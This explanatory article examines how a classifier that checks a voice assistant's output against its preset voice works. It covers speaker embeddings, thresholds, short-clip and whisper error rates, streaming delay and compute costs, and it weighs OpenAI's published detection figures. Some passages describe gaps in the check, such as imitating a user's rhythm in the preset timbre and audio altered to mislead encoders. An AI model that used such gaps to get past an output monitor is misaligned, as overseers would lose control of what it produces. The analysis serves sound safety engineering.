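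At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, as Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's, and Johansson's voice was slightly breathier, but their estimated vocal tract lengths were the same. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

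DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, found no evidence of a match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024). Its chief executive thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice, but added that only OpenAI knew whether it had trained Sky on her recordings. Arizona State ranked how alike the voices sounded, while DeepMedia looked for signs that they came from one person. A different actress with a similar voice would produce both results.

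A voice's resemblance to a real person's can cause legal trouble even without copying. When the singer Bette Midler declined to appear in Ford's advertisements in the 1980s, Ford hired an impersonator, and an appeals court ruled in Midler's favour. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that a jury in Johansson's case would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky's voice as hers. He thought Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI.

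The voice classifier would not have prevented this dispute. It compares the model's output with the chosen voice, so it would not have blocked Sky for a user who had selected Sky, however much the voice resembled Johansson's. A developer has to look for such resemblances before it approves a voice, and could use a comparison like Arizona State's. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had the final say, and she told NPR that she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like until people compared the two voices.

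Such screening would need a limit on acceptable resemblance, and a strict limit would exclude actors who happen to sound like someone famous. The actress who voiced Sky said that people who know her well had never compared her to Johansson, and that the backlash at times felt personal because "it's just my natural voice".

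## How a classifier decides whether two voices match

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o's voice classifier. The usual tool for matching voices is speaker verification, which a bank might use to check that a caller is the account holder. A verification system compares a new clip with recordings of a known speaker and calculates how similar the voices are. OpenAI may use something similar, or it may have trained a classifier directly on its few preset voices. Published error rates for speaker verification therefore show how hard the task is, but not how well OpenAI's classifier does it.

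### From a clip to a score

The first step is to separate the speech from the pauses, which contain no voice to compare. This is easier for a voice assistant than for a bank, because the model's output is a separate audio stream that contains no one else's speech.

Next, a neural network called a speaker encoder converts each clip into a speaker embedding. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) describes a typical encoder. Its input is the energy in 80 frequency bands, measured every 10 milliseconds. The encoder extracts features from these measurements and pools the features over the whole clip. The resulting embedding has a fixed number of values, usually a few hundred, however long the clip is.

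Researchers train encoders to identify the speaker in recordings of thousands of people. *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common training rule that assigns each speaker a direction and requires a clip's embedding to be closer in angle to its own speaker's direction than to anyone else's, by a fixed margin. The embeddings of one person's clips therefore point in roughly the same direction. A trained encoder also works on people outside the training data, so a developer can add a preset voice from a few recordings without retraining.

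The rest is arithmetic. Suppose a developer has n reference clips of the chosen voice, with embeddings e₁ to eₙ.

1. Scale each embedding to length 1: zⱼ = eⱼ / ‖eⱼ‖. The length ‖eⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.
2. Average the reference clips into a single reference vector, also of length 1: v = (z₁ + … + zₙ) / ‖z₁ + … + zₙ‖.
3. Compute the new clip's embedding, scale it to length 1 to get z, and calculate the similarity score: s = z · v. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Because both vectors have length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them.
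4. Compare s with a threshold τ, and block the audio if s is lower.

Kim and colleagues used the same formulas in their tests of voice drift.

The embeddings in this example are invented and have only three numbers each.

| Clip | Embedding | Scaled to length 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | (2, 1, 2) | (0.667, 0.333, 0.667) | – |
| Reference 2 | (4, 4, 2) | (0.667, 0.667, 0.333) | – |
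| New clip A | (6, 3, 2) | (0.857, 0.429, 0.286) | 0.96 |
| New clip B | (1, 2, −2) | (0.333, 0.667, −0.667) | 0.23 |
| New clip C | (2, −1, 2) | (0.667, −0.333, 0.667) | 0.63 |

The second reference embedding is twice as long as the first (6 against 3), so without scaling it would count double in the average. The scaled references add up to (1.333, 1, 1). Dividing this sum by its length, 1.944, gives the reference vector (0.686, 0.514, 0.514). Clip A's score is then 0.857 × 0.686 + 0.429 × 0.514 + 0.286 × 0.514, or about 0.96. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier lets A and C through and blocks B.

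### Setting the threshold

Clip C would pass at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. The higher threshold causes a false alarm if C is the chosen voice sounding a little unusual, and the lower one causes a miss if C is a stranger who sounds somewhat like the chosen voice. Real scores for the chosen voice and for other voices overlap in the same way, so no threshold avoids both errors.

(Papers on speaker verification often use these terms the other way round. For a bank, a miss is a genuine customer whom the system rejects, and a false alarm is an impostor whom it accepts.)

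Researchers usually compare encoders by their equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. At that threshold, a classifier with an equal error rate of 1% would block 1% of clips in the chosen voice and let through 1% of clips in other voices.

The equal error rate is handy for ranking encoders, but it is probably a poor setting for a voice assistant. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, also rank encoders by a cost that takes into account how common each kind of clip is. For a voice classifier, the cost is

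cost(τ) = a × p × F(τ) + b × (1 − p) × M(τ)

where p is the share of clips in the chosen voice, F and M are the false-alarm and miss rates at threshold τ, and a and b are the costs of one false alarm and one miss. Shangguan and colleagues set p at 5% and treat both errors as equally costly. In a voice assistant, p is close to 100%. If one clip in 10,000 were in the wrong voice, a miss would have to be 9,999 times as costly as a false alarm before the two rates deserved equal weight. A developer that worried mainly about annoying its users would set a low threshold. OpenAI, which accepts some unnecessary disconnections, seems to have leaned the other way.

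A threshold also applies to only one encoder, so a developer that upgrades its encoder has to set the threshold again. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) reports that accepting 2% of clips from the wrong speaker required a threshold of 0.475 for the older ECAPA-TDNN and 0.613 for a version of ReDimNet2. A score of 0.55 would therefore pass with ECAPA-TDNN and fail with ReDimNet2.

### Accuracy and clip length

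The best encoders make very few errors on familiar tests. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard set of English clips from online media. Adjusting the raw scores lowered this to 0.12%. ReDimNet2, which is about 48 times smaller, reached 0.29%, though it averaged 0.32% over several training runs.

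Those clips typically last several seconds. Error rates rose steeply when Yin and colleagues tested encoders on shorter pieces of the same recordings. ReDimNet-B4, in the table below, is a mid-sized predecessor of ReDimNet2.

| Encoder | Full clip | 2 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet-B4 | 0.57% | 1.62% | 4.17% | 11.25% |
| FineSpeaker | 0.67% | 1.73% | 3.84% | 9.12% |
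| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.98% | 2.88% | 7.41% | 18.61% |

Half a second of speech contains only a few sounds, so the embedding depends heavily on which sounds those are. Over several seconds, their effect mostly averages out. Yin and colleagues designed FineSpeaker for short clips, and it overtakes ReDimNet-B4 when clips are cut to one second. Even so, its error rate at that length is nearly six times its rate on full clips.

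For a voice classifier, only the new clip has to be short, because the developer can prepare a longer reference in advance. *DAME* (2026) reports a similar test, with five seconds of reference speech and one second of new speech. ResNet34, a common type of encoder, had an equal error rate of 4.33%, compared with 1.02% on full clips. Training designed for varying clip lengths reduced the short-clip rate to 3.29%. So five seconds of reference speech did not make up for the short clip, although a developer could use far more for a preset voice.

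Short clips are even harder to match correctly when the speakers sound alike. In VoxCeleb1-H, a more difficult test from the same collection, the two people in each comparison share a gender and nationality. ReDimNet-B4's equal error rate on this test was 1.46% on full clips and 6.44% on one-second clips. A classifier would face much the same problem with users who sound like the preset voice they have chosen.

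Reference clips should also be about as long as the clips the classifier will check. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) split each speaker's recordings into short and long groups, then measured how well encoders could tell the groups apart. Since both groups came from the same person, an encoder that captured only the voice would do no better than guessing, which gives an equal error rate of 50%. The seven encoders averaged between 30% and 39%, so their embeddings also reflected clip length. A developer that compared one-second clips with a reference made from long recordings would lower the scores of its own preset voice.

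Results on VoxCeleb can also make encoders seem more accurate than they are in other conditions. Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 encoders in 11 kinds of situation, including distant microphones, overlapping speakers and changes of speaking style. The most accurate was the same type as Li and colleagues' encoder and was trained on the same two speech collections, but its average equal error rate was 9.96%.

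A preset voice should be easier to verify than the voices in most of those situations. The developer can check clean audio before it reaches a loudspeaker, collect hours of reference speech, and tune the classifier for a few known voices. But a voice assistant can talk for many minutes, and if any false alarm could end the conversation, even a 1% false-alarm rate per clip would soon interrupt it.

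### Which voice to compare with

A developer also has to decide which voice, or voices, the classifier should compare the output with. There are three main options.

A **chosen-voice check** compares each clip with the one voice selected for the conversation and blocks anything too different. It can catch the user's voice, a stranger's or another preset voice without a recording of any of them. But if the user sounds very similar to the chosen voice, an imitation of that user could score high enough to pass.

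An **approved-list check** compares each clip with every preset voice and lets it through if any score reaches the threshold. It works without information about which voice the user selected, but it misses a switch from one preset voice to another. Each voice on the list also gives a wrong voice another chance to pass. If a stranger's voice had a 1% chance of matching each preset voice, its chance of matching at least one of nine could be as high as 9%.

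OpenAI's system card has wording that fits each of these checks, but its tests suggest the chosen-voice check, because they counted other preset voices as deviations. A footnote also supports this reading. In it, OpenAI explains that the model should produce audio only in the system voice, one of its predefined voices.

A **protected-voice check** blocks a clip that sounds too much like a particular person, such as the user or a celebrity. It targets the fault in OpenAI's recording, but it would miss any voice not on its list. It would also cause repeated false alarms for a user who naturally sounds like the assistant. A developer could avoid many of these by blocking only clips that are closer to the user's voice than to the assistant's chosen voice, which is the comparison Kyutai made when it tested Moshi.

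Only the protected-voice check needs a voiceprint of the user or protected person, meaning a stored embedding or similar record that can identify someone by voice. A good voiceprint is harder to make than a reference for a preset voice, because the user may be in a noisy room or on a poor line, or may have said only a few words before the first check.

Accuracy would probably also vary between users. *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) breaks down encoders' error rates by age and gender. ReDimNet's rates range from 1.39% for men in their fifties to 13.82% for teenage girls. Some of the groups are small, and the recordings may differ in quality, so the gaps may not come from the voices alone.

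People's voices also change, so a stored voiceprint goes out of date. In *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, the equal error rate of ReDimNet2 rose from 3.34% for recordings made within a day of the reference to 6.35% for those made 365 to 450 days later. At a fixed threshold, the system went from rejecting 5.19% of genuine matches to rejecting 12.96%. In a protected-voice check, rejecting a genuine match means failing to recognise the person the classifier is meant to protect. A preset voice does not age, but a new version of the speech model could change how it sounds.

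### Consent for voiceprints

Biometric privacy law may restrict the protected-voice check. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get their written release. It also needs a public policy on when it will delete the data. People can sue for at least $1,000 over a negligent violation, or at least $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one.

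The Act does not define a voiceprint. A company might argue that an embedding it deletes at the end of a conversation does not count, but that would be risky because the rules cover collecting voiceprints as well as keeping them. A voice assistant can also pick up people who never agreed to its terms, such as a friend in the same room. To protect them from imitation with this kind of classifier, the company would have to make voiceprints of people who might not know the assistant was listening.

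Preset voices raise fewer difficulties because, although the reference may also come from a real person, that person is an actor whose contract with the developer can cover this use. Checking the output against the chosen voice therefore avoids most of the legal problem and still catches most imitations of users. OpenAI has not said whether this influenced its design.

### When the chosen voice sounds different

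An expressive assistant can whisper, laugh, sound frightened or change language without becoming a different speaker. Each of these can lower the similarity score, and when that happens, a check that the output matches the assistant's chosen voice usually raises a false alarm.

Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal cords, and with it the pitch of the voice. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (Gołębiowska and Syga, 2026) measured the effect with recordings of people reading the same texts in a normal voice and in a whisper. The equal error rate of ReDimNet-B6, the largest encoder in its family, was 0.12% when both clips were normal speech and 6.77% when one was a whisper. Extra training on whispered speech cut the second figure to 5.27% but raised the rate for normal speech to 0.28%. The collection has only 36 speakers, 30% of whom were kept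 for testing, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 0.12% and 6.77% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

**Strong emotion** also makes voices harder to match. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found an average equal error rate of 8.3% when both clips were neutral, 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful, and 19.1% when both were fearful. These averages are high partly because they include five encoders not specifically trained to tell speakers apart. The researchers also warn that they could not fully verify how some of their results came about. Even so, the pattern matches the one for whispering.

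Few studies have tried to recognise people by their **laughter**, according to *Laugh Betrays You* (2022), which also notes that the resonances of the vocal tract are higher in laughter than in neutral speech. *Haha-Pod* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2023) collected laughs from more than 240 podcast speakers and called the amount of identity information in such sounds "still a puzzle". Laughs are also often short, which adds the difficulties of a short clip.

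**Singing** changes pitch, vowel length and vocal effort all at once. The closest to a singing test in OpenSVBench compares clips from different genres in CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection that ranges from interviews to singing. Several of the best encoders had equal error rates of 26% to 27% on this test, though singing is only part of the material. In the limited first release of Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing. It gave copyright as the reason, but the rule would also have prevented some false alarms.

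**A change of language** alters the sounds and rhythms of speech, even when a bilingual speaker's timbre stays the same. Baali and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the two clips were in different languages. *Towards Language-Agnostic Speaker Verification* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) likewise notes that encoders still depend on language to some extent. This might help explain why GPT-4o's classifier disconnected too many non-English conversations. OpenAI has not said what languages its reference clips were in, but if they were mostly English, a preset voice would start with a lower score when speaking another language.

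A developer could make separate reference vectors for whispering, laughing and each major language, then use the highest score. The whispering results support this approach, because ReDimNet-B6's equal error rate was only 2.30% when both clips were whispers. But as with an approved list, each additional reference increases the chance that a wrong voice passes.

### Phone lines, codecs and noise

Sound quality can lower scores even when the speaker is the same. Traditional phone systems discard the upper frequencies of speech and compress the rest. Baali and colleagues found that compression reduced encoders' accuracy considerably. *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations* (Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested four encoders, and all of them did worse when recording conditions did not match.

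A poor phone line doesn't affect a chosen-voice check if the developer runs the classifier on the model's output before the audio enters the phone network. A protected-voice check can't avoid the line's effect when the user calls by phone, because the only sample of the user's voice comes over that line.

Speech models also compress sound internally. In *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025), compressing speech with the EnCodec codec at 6,000 bits per second raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate from 0.86% to 2.28%. At 1,500 bits per second, the rate was 10.29%. Moshi's tokens carry 11 bits each, or about 1,100 bits per second. Its codec is newer than EnCodec and may preserve voices better, so these error rates may not apply to it. Still, a developer would be wise to make reference clips from the speech model's own output, because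 the actor's original recordings have not been through the codec.

Noise in the generated audio could have a similar effect. Carbonneau and colleagues compared recordings with copies that had white noise added, so the ideal equal error rate was again 50%. With moderate noise, the average fell to between 15% and 38%, depending on the encoder, so the encoders were partly treating noise as a change of speaker. Changing the balance of high and low frequencies also caused errors in most encoders, but matching the balance before the comparison largely fixed this.

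People can also alter audio to mislead a speaker encoder, and Baali and colleagues found that the encoders they tested were vulnerable to this.

### Impressions in the preset's timbre

An assistant could imitate a user by copying their pace, pauses and turns of phrase while keeping the timbre of its preset voice. A classifier that compares speaker embeddings would probably miss this.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested what embeddings contain by trying to predict measurable features of speech from them. The embeddings predicted average pitch and several measures of voice quality well. They were worse at predicting speaking rate, the length of individual sounds, and how much pitch and loudness varied. X-vectors, an older and less accurate type of embedding, held more of this information than newer ones did. Encoders learn whatever best separates the speakers in their training data, so getting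 better at matching voices won't necessarily make them better at detecting a copied way of speaking.

Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure of rhythm, which compares how long a speaker holds different speech sounds. A developer could add a similar measure, but would then have to decide whether imitating someone's rhythm in the preset voice breaks its rules. By OpenAI's definition it probably does not, because the voice is still the preset one. Listeners who know the person well might disagree, since people also recognise each other by accent, rhythm and habits of pronunciation.

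## Running the check on live audio, and what it costs

OpenAI runs GPT-4o's voice classifier "in a streaming fashion during audio generation", but it has not published how much speech the classifier examines at once, how often it checks, how much delay it adds or what it costs. Published speaker encoders and other speech systems give a reasonable idea of the answers.

### One reply, step by step

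Suppose a model is answering a user's question. It generates the audio in small pieces, each 80 milliseconds long in Moshi's case. The server sends each piece to the user's phone and a copy to the classifier, which keeps the last few seconds of audio. Perhaps once a second, the classifier computes a speaker embedding for that audio and scores how similar it is to the chosen voice's embedding. If the score is too low, the server stops sending audio and ends the conversation.

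The start of a reply is hard to check because the window has no new speech in it yet. If the classifier keeps speech from the previous reply, a reply that begins in the user's voice is mixed with several seconds of the chosen voice, which raises the score. Emptying the window at each turn avoids this but leaves very little speech for the first checks. A short reply like "Sure, go ahead" could end before the window fills.

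A Turkish text-to-speech service described in *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) streams the first chunk of speech immediately, then generates up to two chunks ahead of playback and checks them before sending them. It rejects a chunk that is empty, runs on too long or has a pause of more than a second. For the two built-in voices, it also rejects a chunk whose median pitch is outside the voice's normal range. It regenerates a rejected chunk up to twice and keeps the best attempt. If waiting would make playback stall, it sends the chunk unchecked.

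That last rule suits a service where garbled speech is the main concern, but it would be risky as a safeguard against copied voices. A full-duplex model also can rarely work ahead like this, because what it says next depends on what the user is doing at that moment. To check such a model's speech before the user hears it, a developer would probably have to delay the audio.

OpenAI describes GPT-4o as simply disconnecting when there is a problem. GPT-Live, the newer system, can also steer or interrupt a reply or play a spoken safety message, and in higher-risk cases it can end the conversation. OpenAI doesn't say which of these a wrong voice would trigger. If the system interrupted the reply and started it again, a false alarm would cause a pause instead of ending the conversation.

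### How long the window should be

A longer window gives the classifier more speech to judge. In *Beyond Short Segments*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) tested a large encoder whose equal error rate rose from 2.4% on three-second clips to 5.2% on two-second clips and 18.4% on one-second clips.

Part of that steep rise came from training the encoder on clips of three seconds or more. Training on one-second clips reduced the one-second error rate to 10.3%, and adding a module that compensates for missing speaker information reduced it to 8.3%. But the improved encoder's error rate on three-second clips was 3.2%, worse than the original's. *DAME* similarly reports that a common final training stage on longer clips lowered ECAPA-TDNN's error rate on full clips from 1.08% to 0.94%, but raised it from 4.84% to 5.67% when the new clip lasted one second. A developer should therefore choose the window length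 first and train the encoder for it.

A long window reacts slowly to a change of voice. Just after the change, a three-second window still contains mostly the chosen voice, and the score falls only as the wrong voice fills it. With one check per second, up to four seconds of the wrong voice could pass before a check covers only that voice, although the score would often fall below the threshold sooner. For a one-second window checked four times a second, the limit is 1.25 seconds. Both windows may miss very short bursts, and half a second of imitation fills only a sixth of the longer one.

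A developer could use both lengths, with a strict threshold for the long window and a lenient one for the short window. This would take fairly little extra computation with the FineSpeaker encoder, because one pass could supply both windows. Yin and colleagues designed the encoder to produce a representation of the voice roughly every 20 milliseconds, which software can average over any length of speech. However, the encoder looks about half a second ahead of each point, so a live version would have to wait for that audio or do without it.

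A check that has to finish before playback delays the reply. If the system generated speech at normal speaking pace and waited for one second of audio before playing the first word, GPT-4o's average delay would rise from 320 milliseconds to about 1.3 seconds. With a three-second window, the delay would be about 3.3 seconds, longer than in ChatGPT's original Voice Mode with GPT-3.5.

Running the check in parallel with playback doesn't delay the first word, because the audio plays without waiting for the result. The user may therefore hear some of the wrong voice before the classifier reacts. OpenAI's description fits this arrangement, but it would also fit a system that briefly buffers audio before playing it.

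Faster computers would barely shorten the reaction time, since most of it is spent waiting for speech. *DarkStream* (2025) describes a similar case, a system that disguises voices in real time. It used 60-millisecond pieces of audio and another 140 milliseconds of look-ahead, and its total delay was 203 milliseconds, even though the computing ran more than 100 times faster than real time.

### Hundreds of checks per conversation

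A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one check can be unacceptable over a whole conversation. If f is the false-alarm rate per check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Ten minutes of model speech with one check per second means 600 checks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%, of at least one false alarm, so nearly half of all conversations with nothing wrong would be cut off. Keeping that figure to 1% would require a rate of about 0.0017% per check, or one false alarm in 60,000 checks.

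Reaching such a low false-alarm rate means lowering the threshold, which lets more wrong voices through. A rough estimate assumes that scores for the right and wrong voices follow bell curves of equal width. With the 2.4% equal error rate that Kang and colleagues measured on three-second clips, the classifier would miss about 58% of windows in the wrong voice at the threshold that gives 0.0017% false alarms. With the 18.4% rate for one-second clips, it would miss 99%. A classifier tuned for a few preset voices should do much better, but lowering its threshold would also let more wrong voices through.

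Real checks are not independent, however, because adjacent three-second windows scored every second share two seconds of audio, and because the causes of false alarms tend to last. Saygili and colleagues found that a style instruction alone could lower a voice's similarity to its own plain speech from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. A user who asks for a ghost story might therefore set off several failures in a row, while one who asks for a recipe sets off none. Failures would probably also cluster late in long conversations, since Kim and colleagues found that several models' voices drift over ten minutes.

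When false alarms cluster, they cut off fewer conversations for the same average rate per check. If they came in runs of five, the 0.1% rate would end about 11% of clean ten-minute conversations instead of 45%. But the cutoffs would be less evenly spread among users, and people who like dramatic stories could lose one conversation after another.

One remedy is to block only after several failures in a row. The table below uses the same bell curves and 2.4% equal error rate, and assumes half an hour of model speech split into 600 separate three-second windows. Each row limits false alarms to 1% of clean conversations.

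| Failures needed in a row | False alarms allowed per check | Misses per check | Chance of blocking at the first opportunity | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017% | 58% | 42% | None |
| 2 | 0.41% | 9% | 82% | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2% | 93% | 6 seconds |

Requiring more failed checks makes the classifier better at catching a wrong voice that continues, because each check can use a much stricter threshold. But it also lets the model speak in that voice for three or six more seconds, and a brief imitation might end before enough checks fail.

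Averaging the scores of several windows works similarly. Under the same assumptions, the average of three separate windows would miss a wrong voice only about 0.3% of the time at the strictest threshold, once all three windows contained that voice. Averaging beats counting failures here because it accounts for how far each score is from the threshold. The delay depends on how different the voices are. If the chosen voice scores 0.8, the wrong voice scores 0.2, and the threshold is 0.55, an average of four windows would fall to 0.65 after one window in the wrong voice and 0.50 after two, so the block would come one check late.

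Both methods work best when the chosen voice sounds different only briefly, such as during an odd laugh that affects one window. They help much less when the difference lasts. A whispered story that fails one check will probably fail the next two, and its average score will stay low.

### What the computing costs

Yakovlev and Okhotnikov list how many multiply-add operations speaker encoders need for a two-second clip. Turning those counts into money requires some assumptions:

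- The classifier scores a two-second window once a second, and the model talks without a break.
- One multiply-add counts as two operations.
- A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, performs 50 trillion useful operations a second. This is a small fraction of what the makers of large data-centre chips advertise.
- Renting the GPU costs $3 an hour.

If an encoder needs G billion multiply-adds per check, one conversation uses 2G ÷ 50,000 of a GPU. Multiplying that share by the GPU's hourly price of $3 gives the conversation's cost per hour.

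| Encoder | Billion multiply-adds per check | Cost per hour of speech | GPUs for a million simultaneous conversations | Hourly cost for a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet2-B0 (small) | 0.33 | $0.00004 | 13 | $40 |
| ReDimNet2-B6 (medium) | 13.05 | $0.0016 | 522 | $1,570 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 (large) | 57.9 | $0.0069 | 2,316 | $6,950 |

OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, for GPT-Live-1, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Developers pay separately for any model that does deeper reasoning in the background. Even the large encoder would cost about 0.23% of the voice model's price. A million simultaneous conversations would bring in $3 million an hour, and checking them would cost about $7,000 an hour.

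A developer may not need the large encoder. It beat the medium one on the standard English test because it had additional training data. When both were trained on the same recordings, the large encoder's equal error rate was 0.38%, slightly worse than the medium encoder's.

Timings on an ordinary processor give a similar cost estimate. *FASTDIAR* (2026) describes an encoder for diarization, or working out who spoke when. It produces a new embedding every 80 milliseconds from the last two seconds of audio. Its real-time factor on one processor thread was 0.17, so it needed 0.17 seconds of computing for each second of audio. If a thread rents for $0.05 an hour, the check costs $0.0085 per hour of speech, or 0.28% of GPT-Live-1's price. A million simultaneous conversations would need 170,000 threads and cost $8,500 an hour. A voice classifier would not need new embeddings this often, so it could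 skip much of this work.

The GPU estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because small jobs often leave much of a GPU idle. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the large encoder would cost about 7 cents per hour of speech. If the developer also ran it ten times a second, the cost would reach 69 cents, or 23% of GPT-Live-1's price. The check becomes expensive only if the developer combines a large encoder, inefficient software and very frequent checks. The estimates also leave out spare capacity for busy periods and the work of building and maintaining the system.

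Memory can matter as much as speed. An encoder that starts afresh at each check needs to store only the recent audio, about 64 kilobytes for two seconds of speech at a typical quality. A streaming encoder saves computation by reusing earlier results, but it has to store them for every call. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes a model for live calls, built around the large speech encoder WavLM, that keeps about 115 megabytes on the GPU per call. A million simultaneous calls would need 115 terabytes, which would fill more than 1,400 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. That model does more than recognise speakers, so a voice classifier might need less.

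For most developers, false alarms are likely to cost more than the computing needed to run the check. A ten-minute conversation with GPT-Live-1 costs the customer 50 cents, while checking it with the large encoder costs about a tenth of a cent. If a false alarm drives away a user who would have talked for another ten minutes, the lost revenue would pay for checking more than 400 similar conversations.

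### Cheaper ways to check

**Checking less often** is the simplest way to save compute. One check every three seconds takes a third as much compute as one every second and leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. Ten minutes of speech would include 200 checks instead of 600, so at a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, about 18% of clean conversations would be cut off instead of 45%. But the classifier would take longer to detect a wrong voice, and if each check covers two seconds of audio, one second in every three would go unchecked.

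The developer could run most of the checks at the start of each reply, where the user's voice should first appear if the model mistakenly continues the user's turn. But later audio would then be checked less often, and in OpenAI's recording GPT-4o changed voice partway through an answer.

**Using a small encoder to screen windows for a large one** would save more computation. The small encoder scores every window and passes on only those it can't classify confidently. If that is 5% of windows, ReDimNet2-B0 and w2v-BERT 2.0 together need an average of 3.2 billion multiply-adds per check, about an eighteenth of what w2v-BERT 2.0 needs alone. The large encoder can also confirm a failure before the system ends the conversation, which should reduce false alarms. It can't correct the small encoder when that encoder confidently accepts a wrong voice, because the window is never passed on.

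The pitch check that Saygili and colleagues use could serve as a first stage that takes even less compute. Their female voice ranges from about 200 to 239 hertz and their male voice from about 109 to 132 hertz, so the check would easily detect the female voice turning into a typical man's. It would miss many changes between two men or two women, and it might also flag an excited or frightened delivery in the right voice.

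**Reusing the speech model's own signals** avoids running a full encoder on the finished audio. *TADA* (Dang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adds a small three-layer network to a text-to-speech model to estimate a speaker embedding from the acoustic features the model has just generated. At each step, the system generates several candidates and keeps the one closest to the reference voice. Judging by the layer sizes, scoring one candidate takes about 1.1 million multiply-adds. The model takes two or three steps per second of speech, so scoring one candidate per step takes roughly a hundredth of the computation of running ReDimNet2-B0 once a second. Generating and scoring extra candidates adds to the total.

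Dang and colleagues report that this selection, combined with another change to how the model generates speech, greatly reduced voice drift in long passages. They did not test the network as a classifier that blocks audio. Choosing the best candidate doesn't help if every candidate is in the wrong voice, so a developer would need to add a minimum score. The network's input is the model's internal features, not the finished sound, so it could miss a fault that appears when the model turns those features into audio. A separate encoder would therefore still be useful as an occasional check.

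**Checking only the uncertain parts** has the most detailed figures, though they come from a different task. *Beyond Two Tracks* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates recordings of two people talking into one track per person. The original separation program sometimes swapped the speakers partway through, so the paper adds a small module that compares the program's intermediate output with known samples of both voices, decides which is which, and reports how clear the decision was. The module added 2.8% to the running time. When the decision is unclear, a full speaker encoder checks the finished tracks.

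The module's uncertainty was a good predictor of its errors. The least certain 22.3% of chunks contained 89.2% of the errors. The full encoder had to check 20% of chunks in face-to-face conversations and 36% in phone calls. With this selective checking, speech ended up on the wrong track 1.74% of the time in face-to-face conversations, compared with 2.15% when the encoder alone assigned every chunk. In phone calls, selective checking did worse than the encoder alone, at 0.87% against 0.57%.

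These results give a rough guide to the possible saving. If the large encoder ran on only 20% to 36% of windows, its cost would fall from 0.69 cents per hour of speech to between 0.14 and 0.25 cents, plus a little for the first stage. The error rates are much harder to apply to a voice assistant. Chen and colleagues worked with recorded audio in 30-second chunks, which are far too long for stopping a live reply. Their module also only had to choose between two known people, whereas a voice classifier has to reject unfamiliar voices.

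The errors it looked for were also fairly common, while imitation is rare. Chen and colleagues found no errors in the 3,103 chunks where the module was most certain, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate as high as one in a thousand.

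## What the published detection rates show

OpenAI published accuracy figures for GPT-4o's voice classifier in its August 2024 system card. The figures are for performance "over a conversation", which suggests that each conversation counts once, no matter how many times the classifier checked it.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

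Recall is the share of wrong-voice cases that the classifier flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cases that were in the wrong voice. So in the English test, the classifier flagged every conversation with a wrong voice, and about 4% of the conversations it flagged did not contain one.

An invented test with 960 wrong-voice conversations and 960 clean ones could produce the English figures like this:

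| Conversation | Blocked | Allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong voice | 960 | 0 |
| Clean | 40 | 920 |

Recall is 960 ÷ 960, or 1.0, and precision is 960 ÷ 1,000, or 0.96. A classifier could get perfect recall by blocking every conversation, or perfect precision by blocking only one blatant case.

If OpenAI did count by conversation, the figures also don't measure how quickly the classifier acts. Cutting off an imitation after ten seconds counts the same as cutting it off after one, so users may still hear the wrong voice even when recall is 1.0.

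### What the test contained

OpenAI also writes that its system "currently catches 100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice". OpenAI tested this on speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt, and various human recordings. It does not give the number of samples for any of these groups or explain how the clips relate to the conversations in the table.

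OpenAI also does not define "meaningful". The word could reasonably exclude a single syllable that sounds slightly off, but it could also exclude short slips, or slips into a voice close to the chosen one, which are the cases a classifier is most likely to miss. The significance of the 100% figure also depends on when OpenAI decided which deviations were meaningful. If people labelled them before running the classifier, catching all of them is a real result. If they decided which misses counted after seeing them, the 100% is partly true by definition.

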